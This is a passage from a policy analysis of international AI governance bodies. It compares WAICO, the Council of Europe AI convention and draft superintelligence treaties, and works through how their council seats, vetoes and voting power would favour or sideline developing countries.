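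The table sorts the Shanghai organization's first 37 members by UN regional group, using the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It also shows the 57 states that negotiated the Council of Europe convention (the Council's 46 members and 11 others).

| Regional group | WAICO's first 37 members | Negotiators of the convention |
|---|---|---|
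| Africa | 13 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 15 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 21 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 5 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 28 |
| Holy See (in no group) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 57 |
| LDCs in the total | 10 | 0 |
| SIDS in the total | 2 | 0 |

Only Georgia and Serbia appear in both columns, and Georgia has signed both treaties. Of the Latin American and Caribbean countries listed, five joined WAICO (Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela) and five helped negotiate the convention (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay).

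SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members have nearly half the world's people and territory. By UN figures, their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The 37 did not include India, the United States or any EU country.

Signing the agreement made a state a founding member, but governments also have to approve it at home. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, in a decision published by Xinhua. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 states to approve it and that preparations for full operation were continuing. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

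### The Shanghai Council

WAICO's Council makes its decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. The organization says that any state can join. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards, says WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the first signings. SESEC's account of the agreement does not cover how members fill Council seats, how the Council votes, who pays or whether poorer members get special terms.

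The need for reserved seats depends on who sits on the Council. If every member sits on it, as at the WTO, no state has to compete for a place. At least 29 of the first 37 members belong to the G77, so developing countries would have a large majority even without counting China, whose status as a developing country is disputed.

A smaller Council would require rotation, though the waits would be short at first. With 12 seats and three-year terms, 38 members taking equal turns would each serve once every nine or ten years. If WAICO grew to include every UN member, each would serve about once every 48 years. LDCs make up 27% of the first 37 members, compared with 22% of the UN, which gives them a good chance of winning ordinary seats as long as powerful members do not hold on to those seats.

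Equal status as founders does not guarantee equal votes either. China also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Votes there depend largely on each member's capital, and China has about 26% of the votes. The most important decisions need 75%, so China alone can block them.

### Training and technical standards

China presents WAICO as a remedy for developing countries' weak position in AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that these countries are seriously underrepresented and that the present system is fragmented. WAICO adds another body to that system, although one of its stated priorities is to help the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

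The organization's first priority is capacity-building, through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It also plans to match countries that need AI technology with suppliers. Xinhua quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who promised practical cooperation focused on the global South.

President Xi Jinping made the firmest offer, pledging 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Shared equally among the 134 members of the G77, that would be seven or eight places a year for each country. These places would make a noticeable difference to a health or transport ministry with no AI specialists, but would not come close to staffing a national AI programme. Because the pledge comes from one government, China can decide how many places to offer after 2031, and to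 whom.

The main worry about WAICO concerns standards, which are agreed specifications for things like how to test a system or how two programs exchange data. According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), WAICO's functions include harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Six members of the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, had joined WAICO.

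A company gains when other countries adopt a standard that its products already meet, because its rivals have to redesign theirs. Training can have a similar effect, because officials who learn on one supplier's equipment know how to buy and maintain it and would need retraining if it were replaced. So WAICO's members could end up with Chinese standards without voting for them.

SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects, and leaves open whether members will have real choices or just adopt Chinese-led standards. SESEC has an interest in the answer, because European standards bodies, which compete with Chinese ones, help to fund it. But its point that members have limited technical capabilities is hard to dispute, and a government that cannot assess several standards will probably accept the one that comes with the training.

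Open-source software reduces this dependence because a country can run and change it without asking the supplier, though the country still needs chips and skilled people. The infrastructure bank's record is also more reassuring than its voting shares suggest. It adopted environmental and social rules much like the World Bank's and financed many projects jointly with it, and India, a rival of China, became its largest borrower. However, several rich European countries joined the bank and pressed for such rules, and none of them is in WAICO.

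### What members want

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, before China proposed the organization, Brazilian Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira called for "adequate representation of developing countries" in AI governance and for the involvement of institutions such as the UN, according to O Mundo Diplomático. He warned that letting a few actors control AI could seriously harm democracies.

Brazil joined WAICO amid concern about data protection and technological sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on), Forum Macao reports. A month later, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek to expand Brazil's supercomputing capacity and develop AI models in Portuguese (Forum Macao, *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence*, 2026).

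The Brazilian project gives Brazil some of what it wants. The machines will be in the state of Rio de Janeiro, and a Brazilian research network will carry out the work. But Brazil will still rely on two companies from China, WAICO's host country, for part of its national computing system, which could make it risky for Brazil to oppose China on a technical standard.

African governments have asked for money and computing power as well as representation. In the AI strategy it adopted in 2024, the African Union called for more African data, skills and infrastructure. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a plan for a $60 billion AI fund. Three months later the BRICS group of large emerging economies, which includes Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa, called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. All three countries later joined WAICO, so they probably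 see it as adding to the UN's work rather than replacing it.

China's offer fits an argument from Fudan University in Shanghai that capability matters more than seats. Fudan hosted one of the forums at the July conference (Wu, 2026, *World AI Conference*) and launched an index of AI governance from a global South perspective. The nuclear regime partly supports Fudan's argument, since India has kept its place on the IAEA board through technical skill. But most countries on that board hold elected seats, which did not require them to build reactors. If countries waited until they had advanced AI to ask for a vote, they would have no say in the rules on who may build it.

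### Joining the European convention

The Council of Europe calls its convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks and give people a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights.

A committee negotiated the convention between 2022 and 2024, with 11 states from outside the Council of Europe taking part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The five Latin American countries were the only developing countries among them. Some climate funds also classify a few Council of Europe members, such as Georgia and Armenia, as developing.

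The Council of Europe describes the treaty as open to non-European countries, but the conditions depend on whether a country helped to write it. Article 30, in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lets the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the 11 outside negotiators sign. Any other state needs an invitation, and the procedure has several steps:

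1. The convention enters into force, which requires ratification by five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe.
2. The existing parties all consent to the invitation.
3. The Committee of Ministers, where only the Council of Europe's members sit, votes to invite the state.
4. The state ratifies the treaty as it stands.

Kenya therefore could not sign the treaty on the day it opened, while Peru could. Any party can also block a new state from joining. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to states that share the values of the Council's members (Council of Europe, 2024), which would give a party grounds for refusing.

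Ten parties signed the convention when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. None of the five Latin American states that negotiated it signed that day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in the first half of 2025. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention, which would make it binding on the EU (Council of the European Union, *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

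Once the treaty is in force, every party belongs to its Conference of the Parties, so the treaty reserves no seats. The Conference discusses how countries apply the treaty, recommends how to interpret it, considers amendments and helps settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding. Each party reports to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that.

The convention does not give developing countries longer deadlines or set up a fund for them. It only encourages parties to help other states act in line with its terms and join it. A party from outside the Council of Europe must also help pay for the Conference, in an amount it agrees with the Committee of Ministers.

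### The case for a small group

Critics object that mostly Western states wrote a treaty meant for the whole world. European states, the United States and Canada made up 49 of the 57 negotiating states. An African government that disagrees with a definition can stay out, or join and then try to change it, but it had no chance to argue about the wording during the negotiations.

Defenders of the Council of Europe convention reply that a smaller group of states with similar laws can agree on binding terms, and that others can join once the treaty exists. The negotiators finished in about two years. When all the UN's members negotiated over AI in 2025, they created a panel and a yearly meeting but no duties for governments or companies.

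The convention is binding but loose in places. Each party must address the risks from private companies' AI, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". The United States pressed for this flexibility, and the negotiating group, though mostly rich democracies, had to weaken the text to get this important member to sign. The convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt work that protects national security.

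States that did not help draft a treaty sometimes join it later. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, was drafted by a similar group of European states with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. It now has about 80 parties, including Brazil, Ghana and Nigeria. These three had practical reasons to join, because parties help one another obtain electronic evidence and the Council of Europe trains their police and judges.

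India stayed out of the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, partly because it had no role in the drafting, and Russia campaigned for an alternative at the UN. The General Assembly adopted a second cybercrime treaty in December 2024, 23 years after the first. A small group had set the first treaty's rules early and many countries had accepted them, but that did not prevent a rival treaty. In AI, the rival organization came much faster, a little over two years after the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention.

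A treaty limiting frontier AI would have less time to recruit outsiders than a cybercrime treaty, which can still help police cooperate if a third of the world's countries are missing. If a company could move a banned training run to a country outside the AI treaty, every absent state with enough computing power would be a serious gap. The states that wrote the rules would then need those countries to agree quickly, and would probably have to offer them seats or money.

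### Majorities, money and the agenda

If all 38 WAICO members sat on its Council with one vote each and no vetoes, each would have 2.6% of the voting power. Dominica, with about 66,000 people, would have as much as China. But if dues followed the UN's income-based scale, China would pay about three-quarters of the total.

WAICO could hardly copy the UN and the ozone fund, which limit any one country's share of the budget to 22%. Under that limit, the members other than China would have to pay 78% of WAICO's budget, more than three times what they would owe without it. These members could outvote China on a programme of work but then have no one to fund it. A few more large contributors would make them more independent than extra votes would, but the countries best able to pay have not joined.

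Whoever prepares the papers for a meeting also has influence before any vote. WAICO's Secretariat will be in Shanghai, and China, as host, can most easily lend it staff and technical experts. If the Secretariat drafts a proposed standard and circulates it a week before a meeting, a delegation with one AI adviser can vote against the draft but cannot easily write another. The three Western permanent members of the Security Council have long had a similar advantage as penholders, the members who lead the drafting of resolutions.

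The Council of Europe convention divides these powers differently. A developing country that joined could speak in the Conference of the Parties and propose amendments. It could also block an amendment, since none takes effect until every party accepts it. But the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve each amendment, and a non-European party has no vote there.

Like the developing countries in the negotiations, the United States has no vote in the Council of Europe, but it changed the convention's rules on private companies because European governments wanted its signature. A small African state could not expect the same treatment. Developing countries had five negotiators from Latin America but no bloc large enough for its absence to weaken the convention.

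WAICO's members have a better opportunity while its rules are unsettled. They could ask for a rotating chair, the right for a small group of members to put an item on the agenda, and a share of senior posts in the Secretariat. None of this would cost much. Governments that have signed but not yet ratified can still make ratification conditional on these terms, and China has good reason to listen, since an organization for the global South would look weak if those governments didn't join.

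## A council for a superintelligence treaty: how the seats would work

None of the AI bodies created since 2024 can order a government or company to stop training a model. An agency with that power would need a council to decide when to use it. A draft treaty on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes such a council in some detail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods.

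If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count 50 to 100 models that had passed that limit by mid-2025 in a later version of the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Parties would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) at a declared site open to inspectors. Every party would have 120 days to list its clusters and move them to such sites, with no extra time for developing countries.

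The drafters call their numbers guesses and admit that they do not know international law well, but the text is specific enough that readers can work out who could outvote whom.

### Ten elected seats

A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the treaty. Under Article III of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency's Executive Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have designated seats. A conference of all the parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, five each year, according to "equitable geographic representation". The details are supposed to be in an Annex A, but the published draft has no such annex, so the number of seats for each region is unspecified.

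If all 193 UN members joined, 188 would compete for five vacancies a year:

188 states ÷ 5 vacancies a year = 37.6 years

That average wait assumes states take equal turns, but the draft does nothing to ensure they do. Unlike the UN Charter, it does not ban immediate re-election. If Brazil, Germany, India, Japan and Nigeria won every time they stood, the other 183 states would share 2.5 vacancies a year and wait 73 years on average.

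The regional shares would also be easier to change than the voting rules. The conference can revise the annex that sets the shares if the council recommends it, which takes eight votes, so a region could lose a seat even if its states objected. A change to voting procedures fails if even one party objects, so a single state such as Tuvalu could stop the permanent members from giving themselves vetoes.

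### What the council could decide without a veto

Each of the 15 council members has one vote and none has a veto, so each has 1/15 (6.7%) of the voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index. That is about 36 times the share held by an elected member of the UN Security Council.

| Decision | Votes needed if all 15 members vote |
|---|---|
| Order an inspection of a suspected site | 8 |
| Recommend a budget to the conference | 8 |
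| Extend an emergency rule | 8 |
| Find that a state broke the treaty, and require it to give up AI hardware | 8 |
| Exempt an activity, such as medical AI, from the training limits | 10 |
| Appoint or remove the Director-General | 10 |

The ten elected members could appoint the Director-General without any votes from the five permanent members, who could block the choice only if an elected member joined them. Eight elected members could also order the United States or China to give up chips.

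The council needs ten members present to meet, so the five permanent members would have one crude defence, which is to stop all business by staying away along with one ally.

The council only recommends a budget. The conference adopts it, and each party there has one vote, so the G77's 134 members would have a comfortable majority. Dues would follow a scale based on the UN's, but the council would set the highest and lowest shares, so eight council members could raise the limit on what the largest contributor pays.

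That control would not extend to capacity-building, which the draft leaves to voluntary contributions. Developing countries could vote for more inspectors and have rich states pay most of the cost, but they could not make anyone pay to train their officials. The IAEA's members have argued over the same arrangement for decades.

In an emergency, when a delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Members have 24 hours to reach consensus and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. If only ten members attend, six votes are enough to approve the change, and a tie ends it.

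An inspection is harder to approve than an extension of an emergency rule because it needs a majority of the whole council. A vote of seven to six would be enough to extend the rule but not to approve an inspection.

### Four ways to fill the seats

Applying the seat formulas of older bodies to this council shows how much the missing annex matters. The calculations assume that all 193 UN members join and all 15 council members vote. They count every elected member from Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean as developing, which may overstate the number of developing states because the Asia-Pacific group could elect Japan.

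Under the Security Council's regional split, seven of the ten elected seats would go to Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, which are largely developing regions. Together with China, those seven members would have the eight votes needed to order an inspection.

The majority is fragile because it would end if one member defected or Japan held a seat for a term. The seven such members elected to the Security Council for 2026 were Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. All seven seem unlikely to vote with China on any AI question.

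Under the IAEA's technical test, the five designated seats would go to the states most advanced in AI, and any region without one would get a designated seat for its most advanced member. If the top five were the United States, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, then Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe would each get a designated seat. If those three seats came out of the regions' elected seats, the council would have eight designated members and seven elected ones.

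Developing countries would have nine votes, but most of them would find it harder to get a seat. If South Africa always held Africa's guaranteed seat, the average wait for the other 53 African states would rise from 36 years to 53. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the 32 states that weren't designated would share one elected seat and wait 64 years. Eastern Europe's only seat would go to the same state for as long as it stayed ahead, and the other 22 would never serve.

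France would also lose its guaranteed place. Governments would argue over the ranking, as the IAEA's members did, and the choice of measure could change the result. An AI test that counted minerals for electronics, as the IAEA's test counts uranium, would help DR Congo, and one that counted chip factories would help the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment those factories use.

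The council would reserve one elected seat for a least developed country (LDC) and one for a small island state, as the Adaptation Fund's board does. If each group's members took equal turns, each of the 43 LDCs would hold its reserved seat once every 86 years, and each of the 37 island states in the UN once every 74. In 2026 the Security Council had three LDCs among its elected members without reserving seats for them, but no small island state, so island states have more to gain from reserved seats.

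The number of votes developing countries hold depends on which regions give up the two seats. Developing countries still have eight votes if Africa and Latin America give up one seat each, but ten if the Western group gives up both. Ten votes are enough for them to choose the Director-General on their own.

Under a **double majority**, the seats would follow the regional split, but each decision would need a majority of the developing members and a majority of the developed ones. With eight developing members and seven developed ones, a proposal would need at least five votes from the first group and four from the second. The ozone fund also requires two-thirds of all votes, but this version would not.

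| Formula | Developing members, with China | Other members | Can the developing members order an inspection alone? | Who can block one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional split | 8 | 7 | Yes, if all agree | Any eight members |
| Technical test | 9 | 6 | Yes, with one vote to spare | Any eight members |
| Reserved seats from Africa and Latin America | 8 | 7 | Yes, if all agree | Any eight members |
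| Reserved seats from the Western group | 10 | 5 | Yes, with two votes to spare | Any eight members |
| Double majority | 8 | 7 | No | Any four from the same side |

The same totals determine whether the council recommends a budget or extends an emergency rule. Under the first two formulas and both versions of reserved seats, the developing members could do either on their own if they voted together. The developed members could do neither unless some developing members joined them or, on an emergency rule, abstained. Under the double majority, four developed members could block the council's budget recommendation. But the draft does not clearly require a recommendation before the conference adopts a budget, so blocking it might achieve little.

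Requiring a double majority for inspections would be dangerous. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and one other Western member could block an inspection of an American data centre, and four developing members could do the same for a site in China. A blocked vote on the ozone fund usually does no worse than delay a project, but a blocked inspection could allow a banned training run to continue. Four members on either side could also let an emergency limit lapse after 30 days, however serious the danger.

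It would make more sense to use the double majority only for decisions about money and to decide inspections by simple majority. This would give rich countries some assurance about costs and developing countries some assurance about how the agency spent its funds, but neither group could shield a suspect site from inspection.

China's status matters most under this rule, because this is the only formula here in which legal category affects the count. To block a decision, China would need three allies from its own category. It would look for them among the seven elected developing states if it were classed as developing, or among the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and three elected members from Europe or the Western group if it were classed as developed.

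### Other draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban on systems above 10²⁴ operations, but it leaves the council for later. The parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency to enforce the ban. They would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the limit. Another article of the treaty would commit them to work toward sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world, but it sets no deadline and creates no fund. The NPT's vague promise of technology suggests that a state could demand little under such wording.

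Miotti's draft also requires states to report suspected violations to the Security Council. All parties would take part in the annual conference, but a permanent member of the Council could veto any Council action against itself or an ally.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign active in 2024, proposed an assembly to write a treaty, with votes weighted mainly by population and GDP. GDP's weight would fall to zero as people in member states gained literacy and internet access. The 43 least developed countries (LDCs) have about 14% of the world's people but just over 1% of its output. If population and GDP counted equally at first, LDCs would have about 8% of the votes, rising to 14% once GDP no longer counted. One vote per country would give them a larger share, since they make up 22% of UN members.

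Under the same plan, states that joined early would get temporary extra votes and economic benefits. This would reward a small country for taking a risk before the large ones commit. But superpowers would also get temporary advantages, and the United States and China could each take part only after the other had joined. An early member could spend years building the organization and then lose much of its influence as soon as those two joined.

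Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. They take a more conventional approach and want a system centred on the UN. They argue that differences in development and priorities make cooperation harder, but that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders.

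The sharpest contrast is the later version by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every decision, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. There would be no conference of the parties. The council could invite other states to debate, show them sensitive information and admit more members, but no other state would be entitled to a vote. Only council members would fund the regular budget, so a poor country outside it would owe no dues.

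Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve changes. They also expect powerful states to join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests.

Giving two states a veto need not mean excluding everyone else. The 15-member council could keep its ten elected seats and its eight-vote majority but let some members block decisions. If the five permanent members had vetoes, an elected member would be pivotal only by voting eighth, after all five of them and two of the other nine elected members. There are 36 ways to choose those two:

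voting power of an elected member = 36 × 7! × 7! ÷ 15! = 0.07%

| Members with a veto | Voting power of each veto holder | Voting power of each other member |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.7% |
| United States and China | 40% | 1.5% |
| All five permanent members | 19.9% | 0.07% |

With five vetoes, elected members would have even less power than on the Security Council, because a proposal would need votes from only three of them instead of four. If only the United States and China had vetoes, each elected member would have about 22 times as much power as with five. If developing countries had to accept vetoes to get those two states into the treaty, they would have good reason to resist giving vetoes to Britain, France and Russia as well.

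### Arguments for guaranteed seats

A ban needs every country to join, or the banned work will move to countries outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country through influence, security benefits and access to AI, with sanctions if those fail, and they do not conclude that every country needs a vote. That may work while advanced AI requires thousands of chips from a few suppliers. But they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level each year. Sixteen H100s running constantly would take about two years to complete a run at the treaty's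 limit. After five more years of such progress, the same chips could get the same result in three days. The treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but if it failed, almost any country could host the work, and the agency would depend on local police and officials to find it.

Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates already host large data centres, and countries with cheap power want more. The agency's inspectors would need quick access to these sites, which is easier if the host government regards the rules as partly its own. This is a reason to give seats to host countries, many of which are fairly rich, but it isn't a reason to give them to Chad or Tuvalu. Suppliers can also put pressure on an uncooperative host by refusing to ship it chips, and under the draft treaty all sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial.

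Poorer countries supply the minerals, and DR Congo's cobalt gives it some bargaining power over the electronics industry. It would have less power over this treaty, because monitoring under the draft starts at the chip factory and mines have no duties. Most Congolese cobalt also goes to China for refining, so Chinese firms control the next step. Mineral exporters could still demand a seat as a condition of joining.

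The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates deep-sea mining, already gives seats for this kind of interest. ISA's *Secretary General Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes a 36-member council with four seats each for major consumers, investors and exporters of minerals. Six more seats go to developing states with special interests, then held by Bangladesh, Brazil, Fiji, Jamaica, Lesotho and Uganda, and 18 are allocated by geography. A majority of the consumers, investors or exporters can block an important decision, and so can a majority of the developing states in the special-interest and geographic seats combined. An AI council with similar groups for chip makers, AI developers and data-centre hosts would represent more kinds of leverage, but three votes in a group of four could stop an inspection.

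*People should have a say in rules that others may use force to impose on them.* This argument seems the most persuasive one for this treaty. The treaty authorizes parties to seize chips, sabotage computer systems and even attack facilities, as a last resort, to prevent superintelligence. They could do so in a state that never joined. A country can normally avoid a treaty's burdens by staying out, but a country that stayed out of this one would lose access to AI chips and remain a possible target.

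A supporter of the two-member council could argue that every country benefits if the ban prevents human extinction. They could add that countries consent when they ratify, but ratifying under threat of sanctions is weak consent. The 15-member council would at least review each attack afterwards, and ten elected members would take part. Under the two-member version, only the United States and China could vote on whether either of them had gone too far.

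### Arguments against them

The voting rule affects a council's speed more than its size does. A larger council is slower because delegates from fifteen governments need time to consult their capitals, and some governments will have no AI specialist to ask. But two members with vetoes can deadlock indefinitely, while the Director-General in the 15-member design can act at once and get a decision within about a day of the council taking up the matter.

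The draft's main gap is that it sets no deadline for the council to vote on an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection requested by one member go ahead unless three-quarters of the whole Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the same rule, a council of 15 would need 12 votes to stop an inspection, so any four members could ensure that it went ahead. The choice between seat formulas would then matter much less for inspections, and a slow delegation could not delay one by failing to respond.

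*More members mean more leaks.* Evidence about a suspected site may come from spies or reveal a company's methods, and a small foreign ministry is an easy target for hackers. The United States might share less intelligence with 15 states than with one. The draft limits the damage by having inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty and by letting the inspected state reject individual inspectors. The IAEA's board, which has 35 members, also handles sensitive findings. However, the less the elected members see, the more they have to trust a summary from the states that collected the evidence.

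*Rich states will buy votes.* Developing countries already receive more US aid while they sit on the Security Council, even though their votes there have little formal power. On a council without vetoes, a vote would be worth much more. A power two votes short could offer two members the typical increase, about $16 million a year each. The total of $32 million a year is far less than the price of a large data centre.

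Leaving developing countries off the council would end the pressure on how they vote, but only because they would no longer have a vote. The agency could instead reduce the pressure by paying for members' advisers out of its regular budget. Voluntary capacity-building money increases the pressure because donors control it.

The most serious objection is that the great powers will refuse to join without a veto. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Xinhua's Chinese service reports that Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. None of the three seems likely to accept orders from eight elected members.

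But a general veto would let the countries with the most advanced AI block inspections of their own sites, which are the inspections that matter most. It might be enough to give the United States and China each a veto over any loosening of the training limits, so that neither had to fear the other buying a majority for a weaker rule, while a simple majority still decided on inspections. If they refused that too, developing countries would have to choose between no treaty and one that gave them little say, and their choice would depend on how likely they thought the disaster was.

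### The Finland and Norway appeal

Two days before that Security Council meeting, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds, but it does not include voting rules for the institution. It also asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

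The appeal contains two general assurances for developing countries. Stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and countries in all regions should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The appeal does not mention seats, votes or money.

The appeal launched with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Eleven of the countries belong to the Western group, four to Asia-Pacific, three to Eastern Europe and two, Kenya and South Africa, to Africa. None was from Latin America or the Caribbean, and none was a least developed country. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries four days later. France had joined by then, but the United States, China and the United Kingdom had not.

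The arguments about seats apply more to some of the institution's possible tasks than to others. If it only convened states after a model passed a threshold, every government could attend, as at the UN's Global Dialogue. If it verified compliance, someone would have to decide whom to inspect and how to respond to a violation. It would then almost certainly need a council, and the 173 UN members that did not sign at the launch would have no reason to leave its design to the 20 that did.

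Some leaders want to go further or start smaller. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, whose foreign minister signed the appeal, called for a UN convention on AI, as Jahangir and Hendrix report. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A narrow ban would require less of poor countries than a limit on all advanced training, so they would have less reason to hold out for seats. States that wanted to check compliance would still need inspectors.

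An even smaller step followed on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which cites the appeal. They promised common methods for evaluating frontier models and faster warnings about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing such information would help. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Sierra Leone was the only LDC to sign.
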